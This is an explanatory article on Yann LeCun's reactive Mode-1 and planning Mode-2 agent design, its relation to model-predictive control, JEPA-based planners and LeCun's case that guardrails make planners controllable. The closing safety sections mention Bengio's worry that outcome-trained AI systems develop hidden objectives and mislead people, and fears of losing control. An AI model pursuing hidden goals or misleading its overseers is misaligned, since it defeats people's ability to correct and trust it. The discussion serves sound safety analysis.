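# Mode-1 and Mode-2: reacting and planning in Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous AI

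## How the two modes work in LeCun's 2022 paper

Mode-1 and Mode-2 are two ways for an artificial agent to choose its actions. In Mode-1, the agent reacts, using a learned function called the policy to turn what it currently perceives directly into an action. In Mode-2, the agent plans, using a learned model of its surroundings to predict the results of different courses of action and taking the one with the lowest predicted cost. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, introduced both terms in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He numbered them after System 1 and System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for fast and slow thinking.

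LeCun posted the position paper in June 2022 on OpenReview, a website where researchers publish drafts and comment on each other's work. He presented it as a vision, claimed no priority for any of its ideas, and credited almost all of them to earlier authors. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he called it a working document and said he was waiting for comments and further references. VentureBeat reported that it was basically his work plan for the next decade. He presented as his own mostly the way the ideas were put together, including the overall architecture, methods for training the model of the world, and a way to plan at several levels of detail. He did not include plain Mode-1 or plain Mode-2 among these contributions.

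LeCun's design is meant to address how slowly machines learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a turn too fast makes the car skid. LeCun attributes the difference to people's model of how the physical world works, which is good enough for them to predict the skid without experiencing it. He wanted to give machines such a model, learned mostly by observation, and a way to act on its predictions.

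### The six modules

The agent has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and fills in what the sensors miss. The actor, which contains the policy, proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors or other effectors. Short-term memory stores observed and predicted states together with their costs. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, for instance by adjusting which features perception extracts from a scene.

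That leaves the cost module, which turns a state into a single number, the energy. LeCun describes it as the agent's level of "discomfort", and the agent's overall objective is to keep it low over time. The number is a sum:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designer hard-wires and learning cannot change. In a robot, it might rise as the battery runs down. TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. To train it, the agent retrieves a past state and a later intrinsic cost from memory, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction for that state and the later cost. IC and TC are each weighted sums of several terms, and the configurator sets the weights so the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

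All the modules are differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. With the modules chained together, the agent can calculate how a small change to a proposed action would raise or lower the predicted cost. In Mode-2, the agent relies heavily on this quantity, called the gradient, to find actions with a lower predicted cost.

### Mode-1: reacting

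Choosing an action in Mode-1 takes two computations. Perception encodes the raw input x into a state, and the policy A maps the state to an action:

s[0] = Enc(x)

a[0] = A(s[0])

The action then goes to the effectors. Meanwhile, the cost module computes C(s[0]) and stores the state and its cost in memory, where the critic can later learn from them. The agent may also run the world model for one step, compare its prediction with what happens next, and correct the model. Neither the cost nor the prediction affects the choice of action.

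The reactive policy in Mode-1 can be a complex network that uses short-term memory as well as the current state. But Mode-1 has no way to work out from the cost which action would have been better, because the cost depends on how the real world responds to the action, and that response can't be differentiated. An agent limited to Mode-1 would have to try slightly different actions and observe the resulting costs, which LeCun considers slow and potentially dangerous.

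### Mode-2: planning

In Mode-2 the world model takes the real world's place on that path. Perception estimates s[0] as before. The actor proposes a whole sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], and the world model predicts the state after each of them by taking its own last prediction as the next starting point:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to a total for the plan:

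F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the sequence to lower F, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring as often as necessary. Once the search settles on a low-cost sequence, the agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, then perceives the new state of the world and plans again. It stores the states and costs in memory to train the critic.

LeCun leaves open how the actor should lower F, but he prefers gradient descent, which works well when the cost changes smoothly with the actions. Where the actions are discrete, or a tiny change in one can abruptly change the outcome, he falls back on search methods such as dynamic programming and tree search. He concedes that the optimization may be very difficult in practice, and later work suggests that this caution was reasonable. Four years later, *Dream-MPC* (2026) reported the first gradient-based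 planner with a learned world model to outperform its gradient-free equivalent, and that planner needed both a regularization term for uncertainty and the reuse of previously planned actions.

These equations also assume that each action has one predictable result. To handle uncertainty, LeCun gives the model extra variables that represent what it cannot predict, such as which way another driver will turn. If each step has k possible outcomes, t steps have k^t possible sequences of outcomes, so the planner has to sample and prune them. It can then minimize the average cost across the sampled sequences, or penalize plans whose cost varies a lot between them.

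### A four-position example

A small example shows how much the length of the plan matters. An agent is on a line with four positions, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 0. It starts at position 0. At each step it can move one position or stay where it is, and it incurs the cost of the position where it ends the step. In this example, its world model and cost estimates are exact.

| Steps ahead | Best plan starting left | Total | Best plan starting right | Total |
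|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | right | 5 |
| 2 | left, stay | 2 + 2 = 4 | right, right | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 3 | left, stay, stay | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | right, right, stay | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |

Plans that begin by staying put are never the best: the lowest total costs they achieve over one, two and three steps are 3, 5 and 7. The agent therefore goes left if it plans one or two steps ahead, and right if it plans three. To reach the zero-cost position, it must first cross a high-cost one, and a shorter plan ends before the lower cost afterwards makes up for the crossing. Going left is also hard to undo. Once the agent is at −1, even a three-step plan keeps it there, because staying costs 6 and walking to position 2 costs 8. It would have to plan five steps ahead for leaving to have the lower cost.

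A good critic can account for the cost of steps the agent doesn't plan. Suppose the critic has learned that the lowest total cost of the next two steps is 4 from position −1 and 0 from position 1. An agent that plans a single step and adds the critic's prediction for the position it reaches now compares 2 + 4 for going left with 5 + 0 for going right, and goes right. The simplest critic in LeCun's paper predicts the cost at only one later moment, but he allows for critics that predict combined future costs.

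### Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning

LeCun describes Mode-2 as essentially model-predictive control, a method control engineers have used for decades. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard recipe. At each step, the planner finds the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward over a fixed number of steps, including an estimate of the value of the final state. It then takes the first action and replans. Reward is cost with the sign reversed. LeCun's formula differs slightly in that it counts the critic's estimate at every predicted state, while Murphy's counts the value estimate only at the end. Dimitri Bertsekas, in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), traces the idea to the control and operations research of the 1960s and 1970s, and the name to applications in chemical plants.

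LeCun says his design differs from classical control because the agent learns its world model and its cost function, although the critic is the only part of the cost function it learns. He insists that the other part, the intrinsic cost, stay fixed. Learned models were not new to control either. LeCun's own survey of earlier work cites a 1978 method that fitted its model during operation, as well as neural-network models from the early 1990s. His design probably departs from this work mainly in scope, since he wants a single model, learned largely from watching the world, to serve many tasks. He proposes to build it as a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of network that predicts abstract representations of what comes next and leaves out details such as the exact movement of leaves.

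In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and the environment usually supplies those rewards. The agent then has no formula for the reward, so it has to act to find out what an action is worth. LeCun instead puts a formula for the cost inside the agent, which can apply it to predicted states as well as observed ones. As Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, the agent can therefore predict a future cost without taking a real action.

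The contrast is weaker for model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns a world model and often plans with it. Here LeCun is concerned with what the model learns from. If it is trained mainly to predict observations, the agent learns mostly from those observations and only a little from reward.

### From a distant goal to subgoals

Planning far ahead in small steps soon becomes unmanageable. With three choices per step, there are at most 27 three-step plans but up to 59,049 ten-step plans, and errors in the model's predictions build up along the way. LeCun proposes planning at several levels, which splits a distant goal into a series of nearer ones that short plans can reach. A commute divides into getting to the station and catching a train, getting to the station divides into leaving the house, starting the car and driving, and the divisions continue down to muscle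 movements. In a two-level agent, a second encoder turns the detailed state s[0] into a more abstract one, and a second world model predicts further ahead from there, in less detail. The upper level searches for a sequence of abstract actions that minimizes the cost of its final predicted state. Each abstract action is a condition that the lower level must satisfy by a certain time. In the crêpe-making example in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), one such condition is that the ingredients are properly mixed. A cost module measures how far the lower level's predicted state falls short of the condition, and the lower level looks for ordinary actions that close the gap.

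LeCun notes that optimizing all the levels together would be better than working strictly from the top down. A larger gap is how the configurator could learn to break complex tasks into subgoals, which he also expects it to do. He leaves that question open and calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, have since built a layered planner that uses the upper level's predicted states as subgoals, which raised success in a simulated maze from 18% to 73% (*H-JEPA*, 2026).

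### How plans train the policy

Even with subgoals, Mode-2 takes a lot of computation, because the agent must run its world model many times for each decision. LeCun gives the agent a single world-model "engine", partly to save hardware and partly so that what it learns in one task carries over to others. The configurator can set up this engine for only one task at a time, so the agent can think through only one complex task at a time, a limit LeCun compares to the one humans have. A Mode-1 policy needs only one pass through a network, and several policies, each for its own set of tasks, can run at the same time. The agent therefore benefits from moving a skill from Mode-2 to Mode-1 once it has worked the skill out.

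The transfer works as follows. The agent plans in Mode-2 and obtains an optimized sequence of actions; write ǎ[t] for the planned action at time t. It then adjusts the parameters of the policy to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])),

a measure of the divergence between the planned action and the one the policy would have produced in the same state. After enough of this, the policy yields a good approximation of the plan without any planning. Machine-learning researchers call it amortized inference: the agent pays for the search during training and draws on the result afterwards. (Planning is not the only possible teacher. LeCun also mentions training a Mode-1 policy to reproduce the actions of an expert.)

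The trained policy can then help the planner by supplying a complete first guess at a plan. The policy picks an action for the current state, the world model predicts the next state, and these two steps repeat to the end of the plan. Mode-2 then only has to improve that guess.

In the four-position example, the policy learns from the three-step plan to go right at 0, go right at 1, and stay at 2. After that, the agent at 0 goes right immediately, without predicting outcomes or adding up costs. The policy can also help the planner by suggesting a first plan. Suppose the planner improves a plan by changing one action at a time. If it starts from "left, stay, stay", which has a total cost of 6, any one change raises the total, so it stops there and never finds the plan with a cost of 5. The policy's suggestion is already that better plan.

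In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), Wang, Guo and colleagues built a working version of this loop for simulated robots. They started from TD-MPC2, an earlier planner whose policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. When the task was to make a simple walking figure run, that policy alone did about as well as the planner. With a humanoid or a dog, it did much worse than the planner, which still performed well. Wang and colleagues instead trained the policy to imitate the planner, and fed the policy's suggestions back into the planner's search. Across 42 control tasks, their system learned from less data than earlier methods, most clearly when the body was hard to control. They took the idea from expert iteration, a technique dating from 2017, so LeCun was right not to claim it as his own. Their results are good evidence for the loop between planner and policy, but they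 don't test the rest of his architecture, because their planner maximizes rewards and has no hard-wired intrinsic cost.

*PlayPolicy* (2026) makes the transfer in one direction only, from planner to policy, to gain speed. The planner practises inside a learned world model, and the policy learns to copy the planner's choices. At deployment the policy can act alone, which removes the delay that planning causes. A policy trained this way presumably inherits the world model's errors.

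The policy also reflects the costs that applied when the planner made its plans. Suppose the cost of position 1 rises from 5 to 9. Mode-2, planning three steps ahead, now compares 9 for going right with 6 for going left, and goes left. The old policy still goes right, because it computes its action as a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the cost function C. The cost module will record the 9 in memory when the agent reaches position 1, but the policy won't change until it is trained again.

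The outdated policy does little harm in this case when it only supplies the planner's first guess, but it causes trouble when it acts alone. The planner that changes one action at a time starts from "right, right, stay" at 9, gets to 8 by changing the first action to "left", and reaches 6 by changing the second to "stay".

Frequent replanning is the obvious remedy, and Wang and colleagues found that a little of it helps a lot. They refreshed 0.8% of their stored training examples with new plans, while comparable systems had refreshed 99% or more. But they did this on a fixed schedule during training, whereas an agent acting in the world would have to notice that its policy was out of date. LeCun lets the configurator adjust the policy for the current task, so the agent could in principle change policies when its task changes. He gives no rule for when it should stop relying on a policy and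 go back to planning.

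## Kahneman's analogy, and which AI systems react or plan

People also switch between habit and deliberation, which Kahneman describes as two systems. System 1 is fast and effortless but can be imprecise, while System 2 is slow and effortful but may reach better decisions. Recognizing a friend's face uses System 1, while multiplying 23 by 47 in one's head uses System 2. Psychologists call this a dual process theory. The idea is older than Kahneman's version, and *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) cites work on it from 1974.

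LeCun keeps much of Kahneman's distinction. Mode-1 is quick and takes less effort than Mode-2, which handles one complex task at a time, much as few people can do two multiplications at once. Practice also turns planning into habit, as when a driver no longer has to think about changing gear.

Psychology may also help answer when an agent should go back to planning, a question LeCun left open in 2022. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) lists signals that change how people and animals control their behavior. Pain interrupts plans and triggers reactive behavior, which high stress also favors. Running into a contradiction triggers mental simulation instead. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik think most such signals are fairly easy to compute and could inspire a controller for artificial agents, but so far this is only a proposal.

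Despite the analogy, Kahneman distinguishes his systems by the speed and effort of thinking, while LeCun distinguishes his modes by whether the agent uses a world model and a cost to choose its actions. An agent in Mode-2 therefore doesn't have to be slow or aware of anything. A controller that searched its model and replanned a thousand times a second would be in Mode-2, and a policy network so large that it needed a minute for each action would still be in Mode-1. Mental multiplication, a clear case of System 2, needs no predictions about the outside world.

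In robotics this mismatch rarely matters, because planners are usually slower than policies. It matters a lot for large language models (LLMs), which can spend a long time on an answer without being given a separate world model or a cost function to minimize.

### Do LLM agents plan?

An LLM produces text piece by piece. To turn one into an agent, developers let some of its output trigger actions, such as running a program, and feed the results back as text. Many LLMs also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

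In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) puts LLM agents under System 1. He writes that they map a state to an action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He puts agents that use a world model to search for actions under System 2, and gives those of his own company, AMI Labs, as an example. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he is the company's executive chairman, and it had recently raised over $1 billion to develop world models. He therefore has a stake in the classification. He told the audience that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions.

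Two weeks earlier, LeCun had co-authored a paper that used a different classification. In an appendix to that paper, Dupoux and colleagues describe Kahneman's distinction as between fast parallel inference, such as a single pass through a network, and slow multistep inference, "as in tree search or chain of thought". Under that description, an LLM that reasons step by step is using System 2.

They bring up Kahneman mainly to avoid confusion with a pair of terms of their own. System A is learning from observation, for instance when infants pick up the sounds of their native language or an LLM trains on a fixed body of text. System B is learning from action, as when a child learns to walk by trying and falling. How a system learns and how it thinks are separate matters, they argue, so all four combinations are possible:

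| | System A: learning from observation | System B: learning from action |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1: fast inference** | predictive coding; statistical learning | policy learning |
| **System 2: slow inference** | counterfactual reasoning; causal learning | learning through planning |

Predictive coding means learning by correcting one's predictions of incoming signals. The table helps separate two things that people often confuse about LLMs, how they were trained and how they handle a problem. We can't tell from an LLM's training on static text whether it reacts or deliberates when someone gives it a problem.

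LeCun's two classifications conflict only in terminology. In the appendix he classifies by how many steps the thinking takes, and in the slides by whether the agent searches with a world model. A chain of thought is System 2 by the appendix's criterion. It is Mode-2 only if its steps include predictions of what different actions would do and the agent uses those predictions to choose its action.

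At least one way to think before acting fits neither half of LeCun's slide. Hanna and Corrado studied when thinking can arise from model-free reinforcement learning, which improves a policy from rewards without learning a world model. They added "thought states" and "thought actions" to the usual mathematical description of an agent. A thought action changes the agent's thought state, which can change what its policy does next. It earns no reward and doesn't change the outside world, but it takes up a time step. Because later rewards count for less, an agent whose policy is already optimal never thinks.

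An agent that is still learning may change its thought state before acting, as an example shows. The agent is on a line of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. Under its initial policy, it walks left in one thought state and right in the other. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Suppose the agent is in the thought state where it walks left, and the reward of 1 is four steps to its right. Walking left earns nothing. Changing its thought state and then walking right earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while walking right immediately would earn 0.9³, or about 0.73. After one round of training, the agent changes its thought state and then walks right. After ten rounds, it walks right without changing its thought state first.

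Hanna and Corrado prove that a round of policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ),

where s is the state of the outside world, τ and τ′ are the thought states before and after the thought, and v is the reward the current policy can expect. The policy must already contain some better behavior for the thought to bring out. This makes the starting policy decisive, and they report that open-source LLMs meet the conditions their theory requires. Thinking of this kind involves no forward prediction and no search, so it is deliberation without Mode-2.

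Bush and colleagues examined the inside of a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning and found that it proposed and evaluated future sequences of actions. Seen from outside, the network was a policy with no separate world model. An LLM might do something similar, and only experiments can show whether it does, so its architecture alone is not enough to classify it as System 1.

LeCun concedes a lot about what LLM-based systems can achieve. His slides credit AI with writing code, passing the bar exam, winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proving theorems. Proving theorems is reasoning by any ordinary standard, so the "no reasoning" that his slides attribute to System 1 agents can apply to LLMs only if reasoning means searching with a world model.

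LeCun objects that LLM technology can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He considers language simple and the physical world messy. The success of LLM-based systems in mathematics doesn't refute this, because a proof consists of symbols and its author can check each step without touching anything. That success is strong evidence that these systems can solve hard problems in many steps, but weak evidence about whether they can predict what a gripper will do to a cup. Testing that ability requires physical tasks, both for LLM-based systems and for the planners LeCun favors.

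### What planners built on JEPA have done

AMI Labs intends to build agents that model any kind of sensor data, plan at several levels and carry out new tasks without prior training. The planners LeCun presented in the lecture were research prototypes, several based on JEPA, his design for world models that predict representations. JEPA's two main parts are an encoder, which turns each observation into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which uses a representation and an action to predict the next representation. Training reduces the difference between the predicted representation and the actual one.

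Giving every observation the same representation is an easy way for the encoder to make the predictions perfect, but it makes them useless for planning, because every plan then seems to end exactly at the goal. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA is about preventing it.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, avoided collapse in their robot planner by first training the encoder on about a million hours of video and then freezing it. For the planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, they trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. The data contained no rewards and no labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

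A person gives the robot a task by showing it a picture of the goal. The cost of a plan is the distance between the predicted representation and the representation of that picture. The system has no hard-wired intrinsic cost and no critic. The robot searches for a low-cost plan with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest costs, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The robot then carries out the plan's first action and plans again.

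Assran and colleagues compared this planner with Octo, a policy that had first trained on more than a million recorded robot movements. They trained it further to imitate the movements in Droid, an existing robot dataset from which they had also taken the planner's videos. They tested both on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in that dataset, with ten trials per task in each. The average success rates were:

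| Task | Octo (policy) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The planner handled objects far better than the reactive system, except when it only had to move a box it already held. This is good evidence that planning with a JEPA can work on real robots, but weaker evidence that planning beats reacting in general, because the two systems also differ in their networks and training data.

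The planner was slow, needing 16 seconds for each action on one graphics card. A pick-and-place attempt allows up to 18 actions, so the robot could spend almost five minutes just planning. (A planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action and did worse, which supports LeCun's preference for predicting representations.)

The system also planned only one action ahead. As the four-position example showed, such a planner fails when it first has to move away from the goal, as it does when picking up an object to put it elsewhere. Assran and colleagues worked around this by giving the robot two extra pictures as subgoals, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination. In LeCun's design, the agent would have to come up with these subgoals itself. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several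 positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, made planning much faster. Their model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. The encoder and predictor learn together, so the researchers had to prevent collapse in another way. They minimized

‖ẑ[t+1] − z[t+1]‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where z[t+1] is the real next representation and ẑ[t+1] the predicted one. The second term, with weight λ, pushes the whole set of representations Z toward a bell-shaped distribution that spreads out equally in all directions. If they all became identical, this term would be large.

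LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier planner with a frozen image encoder. LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time in Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. When Maes and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the image, its success rate fell to 86%. This result gives some support for leaving out visual detail, but it comes from only one task.

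The choice of search method made an even larger difference. The 96% came from the cross-entropy method. Adam, a refined form of the gradient descent LeCun prefers, reached 84%, and a plainer form reached only 26%. Maes and colleagues also say that planning remains limited to short horizons, and in their tests the goals were only 25 time steps away.

### A policy that outperformed the planner

*INTACT* (Sun, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) builds on LeWorldModel and makes the search optional. It trains a policy together with the encoder and predictor on recorded demonstrations. The policy receives the current representation z[t] and its difference from the goal's representation, z[goal] − z[t], and learns to produce the recorded action. It is also trained on the difference between the representations of consecutive observations, z[t+1] − z[t], to learn which action causes which change.

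INTACT acts in Mode-1, using a policy that learned alongside a world model. The policy supplies the next block of actions directly. INTACT can also use the predictor to propose later actions, but the agent carries out only the first block before it observes again, so the predictions don't affect what it does.

Sun and colleagues give these success rates, taking those for LeWorldModel from its published results:

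| Task | LeWorldModel, planning | INTACT, policy alone | INTACT, policy and short search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96.0% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 74.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm takes up a set pose) | 86.0% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Two-Room (an agent finds its way through a door) | 87.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Average | 85.8% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The policy took 2.9 to 5.5 milliseconds per decision, while a full search averaged 1.48 seconds. GC-IDM, an earlier system that adds a policy to an already trained LeWorldModel, also did well, averaging 96.0% without any search.

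Scores from different papers are hard to compare, but Sun and colleagues also tested several ways of using their own trained models. A full search without the policy averaged 80.9%. Starting that search from the policy's plan raised the average to 93.8%, still below the policy alone. A short search that stayed close to the policy's plan and tried 384 action sequences instead of 9,000 did best. A wide search apparently replaced good actions with worse ones that the model scored too favorably. On Push-T, however, even the full search without the policy did slightly better than the policy alone.

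All these scores are probably too high. Sun and colleagues repeated their tests with a corrected evaluation that leaves out cases already solved at the start and fixes scoring errors in Reacher and Two-Room. The policy's average fell to 83.3% and the full search's to 65.5%. On Reacher, the policy dropped from 97.7% to 49.6%. The original evaluation came with LeWorldModel, so LeWorldModel's published results presumably have the same problems.

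The tests also favor imitation, because they take their starting points and goals from recorded trajectories in the training datasets, which an imitating policy has learned to copy. LeCun wants planning mainly for tasks that the agent has never practiced, and INTACT's results have little bearing on those. For familiar tasks, the results fit his expectation that a trained policy should take over from the planner.

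### A wider meaning of Mode-2

INTACT acts without planning, but a world model helped shape it, and not everyone would call such a system reactive. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, uses LeCun's two modes to sort robots and self-driving cars. Oh lists industrial robots, household robots and humanoids that play table tennis under Mode-1, which includes both hand-written controllers and learned policies. Mode-2 covers systems that choose actions by reasoning about predicted outcomes. Oh adds that these predictions may be implicit in the system's representations, so the system need not simulate each candidate action step by step.

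Oh's definition of Mode-2 is broader than LeCun's, so the two classify some systems differently. Oh's main example of a robot with an explicit world model is DayDreamer, which trains a policy on imagined sequences of events. Maes and colleagues note that policies trained this way act directly once training is finished and no longer need the world model. Oh counts DayDreamer as a Mode-2 system, but by LeCun's definition it plans only in training and reacts once it is in use. LeCun's argument about safety depends on the narrower definition, because a policy acting alone doesn't compare predicted outcomes, so there is no point at which a safety constraint could rule out a bad plan.

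## LeCun's case that planning systems can be made safe

LeCun argues that people can control a Mode-2 agent more reliably than an LLM, because its designers choose both the goal it plans for and the outcomes it must avoid. He calls the design objective-driven AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An LLM learns to imitate human text. It has no explicit objective that its developers could inspect or change, so they can shape its behavior only through training.
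2. Training covers a limited range of situations, and the LLM may behave quite differently in others.
3. A planner outputs whichever actions minimize a stated objective, subject to guardrails on the states it predicts.
4. The planner applies that objective and those guardrails to every plan, including plans for situations that its training never covered.
5. Designers can therefore control a planner by choosing its objective and guardrails, without having to train good behavior into it case by case.

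In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of data.

### Guardrails on predicted states

In these slides the task objective measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal, while the guardrail costs apply to every state on the way. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

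F = Task(s[T]) + G(s[1]) + … + G(s[T]),

where G is the sum of the guardrail costs. LeCun makes the guardrails immutable, like the intrinsic cost, and he wants them at every level of a hierarchical planner. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent can plan for the worst case instead of the average.

The four-position example shows the appeal of guardrails, although its task cost counts at every step. The best three-step plan went right through position 1 at a total cost of 5, and going left cost 6. Suppose a person now stands at position 1, and a guardrail adds 10 whenever the agent is there. Going right costs 15, so the agent goes left without being retrained. But if the guardrail added only 0.5, going right would cost 5.5 and the agent would walk into the person. A guardrail cost works only if it outweighs what the agent gains by incurring it. A hard constraint would rule out the plan however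 low its cost, but the designer would then have to decide what the agent does when every plan breaks a constraint.

LeCun wanted to control conversation in the same way. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for an earlier talk at MIT, proposes a system that first plans an abstract representation of its answer, using guardrail costs for properties such as factuality and toxicity. A language model then only has to put the planned answer into words. LeCun concluded that there was "no need for RLHF fine-tuning". In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate an LLM's answers and developers train the model toward the higher-rated ones.

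According to an attendee's notes from a 2026 workshop, *Panel Discussion*, LeCun said that much of RLHF consists of learning a reward model, which a planner could use as a cost function. This fits his design, since human ratings would train the cost function and the planner would still choose the actions. But it weakens the contrast with LLMs. Nobody knows how to write a formula for toxicity, so a guardrail against it would also have to be trained, and that guardrail could be wrong about unfamiliar cases, as an LLM can. LeCun's 2023 list of problems to solve includes learning the cost modules.

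### Are LLMs uncontrollable?

In both sets of slides LeCun calls LLMs "doomed" and "not controllable", and backs this up with a short calculation. If each token, or piece of text, has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun thought this couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

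Later results count against this calculation, which assumes that errors are independent and that an LLM never recovers from one. Under those assumptions, a 50% chance of a correct answer after 100,000 tokens would require e, the chance of an error at each token, to be no more than about seven in a million. LLM-based systems now produce long chains of thought that end in correct proofs, so either their errors are that rare or, more likely, they correct many of them. A planner that replans after each action can recover from errors in a similar way.

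The second premise holds up better. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun points out that developers can tune a model for common questions, but there is always a long tail of others. Correct proofs don't show whether a model will behave well in a situation its developers didn't foresee.

The first premise applies more to a bare LLM than to the system a company builds around it, a qualification LeCun himself supplies. In some systems, an LLM generates many candidate answers and a second network rates them, and he no longer counts such systems as pure LLMs. Developers could use the ratings to enforce safety as well as quality. This guardrail would be cruder than the one LeCun wants, because it needn't predict what an action will do, but it would still be an explicit check on an LLM-based agent's output.

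### From built-in drives to guardrails

Safety was a small part of the 2022 proposal. Meta AI said the intrinsic cost would measure, among other things, damage to the agent and violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints", an early form of the guardrail. Steven Byrnes, who disputes the claim that the design is a path to "controllable and steerable" AI, notes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's paper and the publicity around it were already making that claim.

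By July 2023 LeCun was presenting safety as a main advantage of the design. He told his MIT audience that guardrail objectives could make these systems safe and that their makers would keep them "subservient to humans". He also compared writing objectives for AI to making laws, which already set objectives for people and for "superhuman entities". The comparison is partly fair, but courts interpret laws in cases that lawmakers didn't expect, while a planner has no judge to interpret its guardrails before it applies them.

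In August 2025 LeCun was more specific about the guardrails. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, had suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. He named submission to humans and empathy as the main guardrails, and said many simple ones would also be needed, such as not running people over. He compared them all to the instincts of animals and humans.

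Some of these guardrails would be much harder to build than others. An engineer can express "don't run people over" fairly well in terms of positions and speeds. Empathy requires the agent to estimate what people feel and want, and submission to humans requires a rule for when people disagree.

LeCun kept the basic idea in his April 2026 lecture at Brown. He described actions that come from a search "subject to safety guardrails" and listed "controllable and safe" among the properties of the agents AMI Labs intends to build. He told Manyika that he expects people to remain the "boss" even of AI that is better than they are at solving problems.

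### The comparison with aircraft

None of this proves that a particular system will be safe, and LeCun thinks it is a mistake to ask for such proof in advance. In a post on X in May 2024, he compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI with worrying in 1925 about how to control jets that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed. Twin-engine jets now fly halfway around the world very safely, which he credits to decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement rather than a magic recipe. He expects AI to develop in the same way. He had similarly written in 2023 that people would solve the alignment problem, that of getting AI to pursue what they intend, "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". A sandbox is a test environment cut off from anything the system could damage.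 In 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he dismissed doomsday security scenarios by saying that email had brought spam and scams, and that people had fixed those too.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete theory of safety before engineers build anything. It also sets a lower standard than some of LeCun's slides, where he wrote that minimizing costs "gives guarantees". Minimization guarantees at most that no other plan has a lower predicted cost, and only if the search is exhaustive. Whether that plan is safe in the real world depends on the accuracy of the predictions and the design of the costs, both of which engineers would have to improve by testing.

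Aviation became safer partly because each crash did limited damage and investigators could study it. Trial and error works well when failures are visible and limited in scale, and when tests resemble real use. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that its worst failures would meet these conditions. The aircraft analogy doesn't answer them, because it assumes that engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes.

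### Bengio's alternative

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, would rather start with a system that has no goals. As Fortune (2026) described it, his proposed "Scientist AI" would give truthful answers based on transparent, probabilistic reasoning and would not try to please or persuade anyone. Bengio worries that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead people.

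In an exchange with Bengio in February 2026, LeCun answered that a system without an objective is useless. That seems too strong even by his own account, since he told Manyika that a scientist could use a world model to run virtual experiments, by asking what would happen after a given series of interventions. The model would need no objective beyond accurate prediction, though the scientist would have one.

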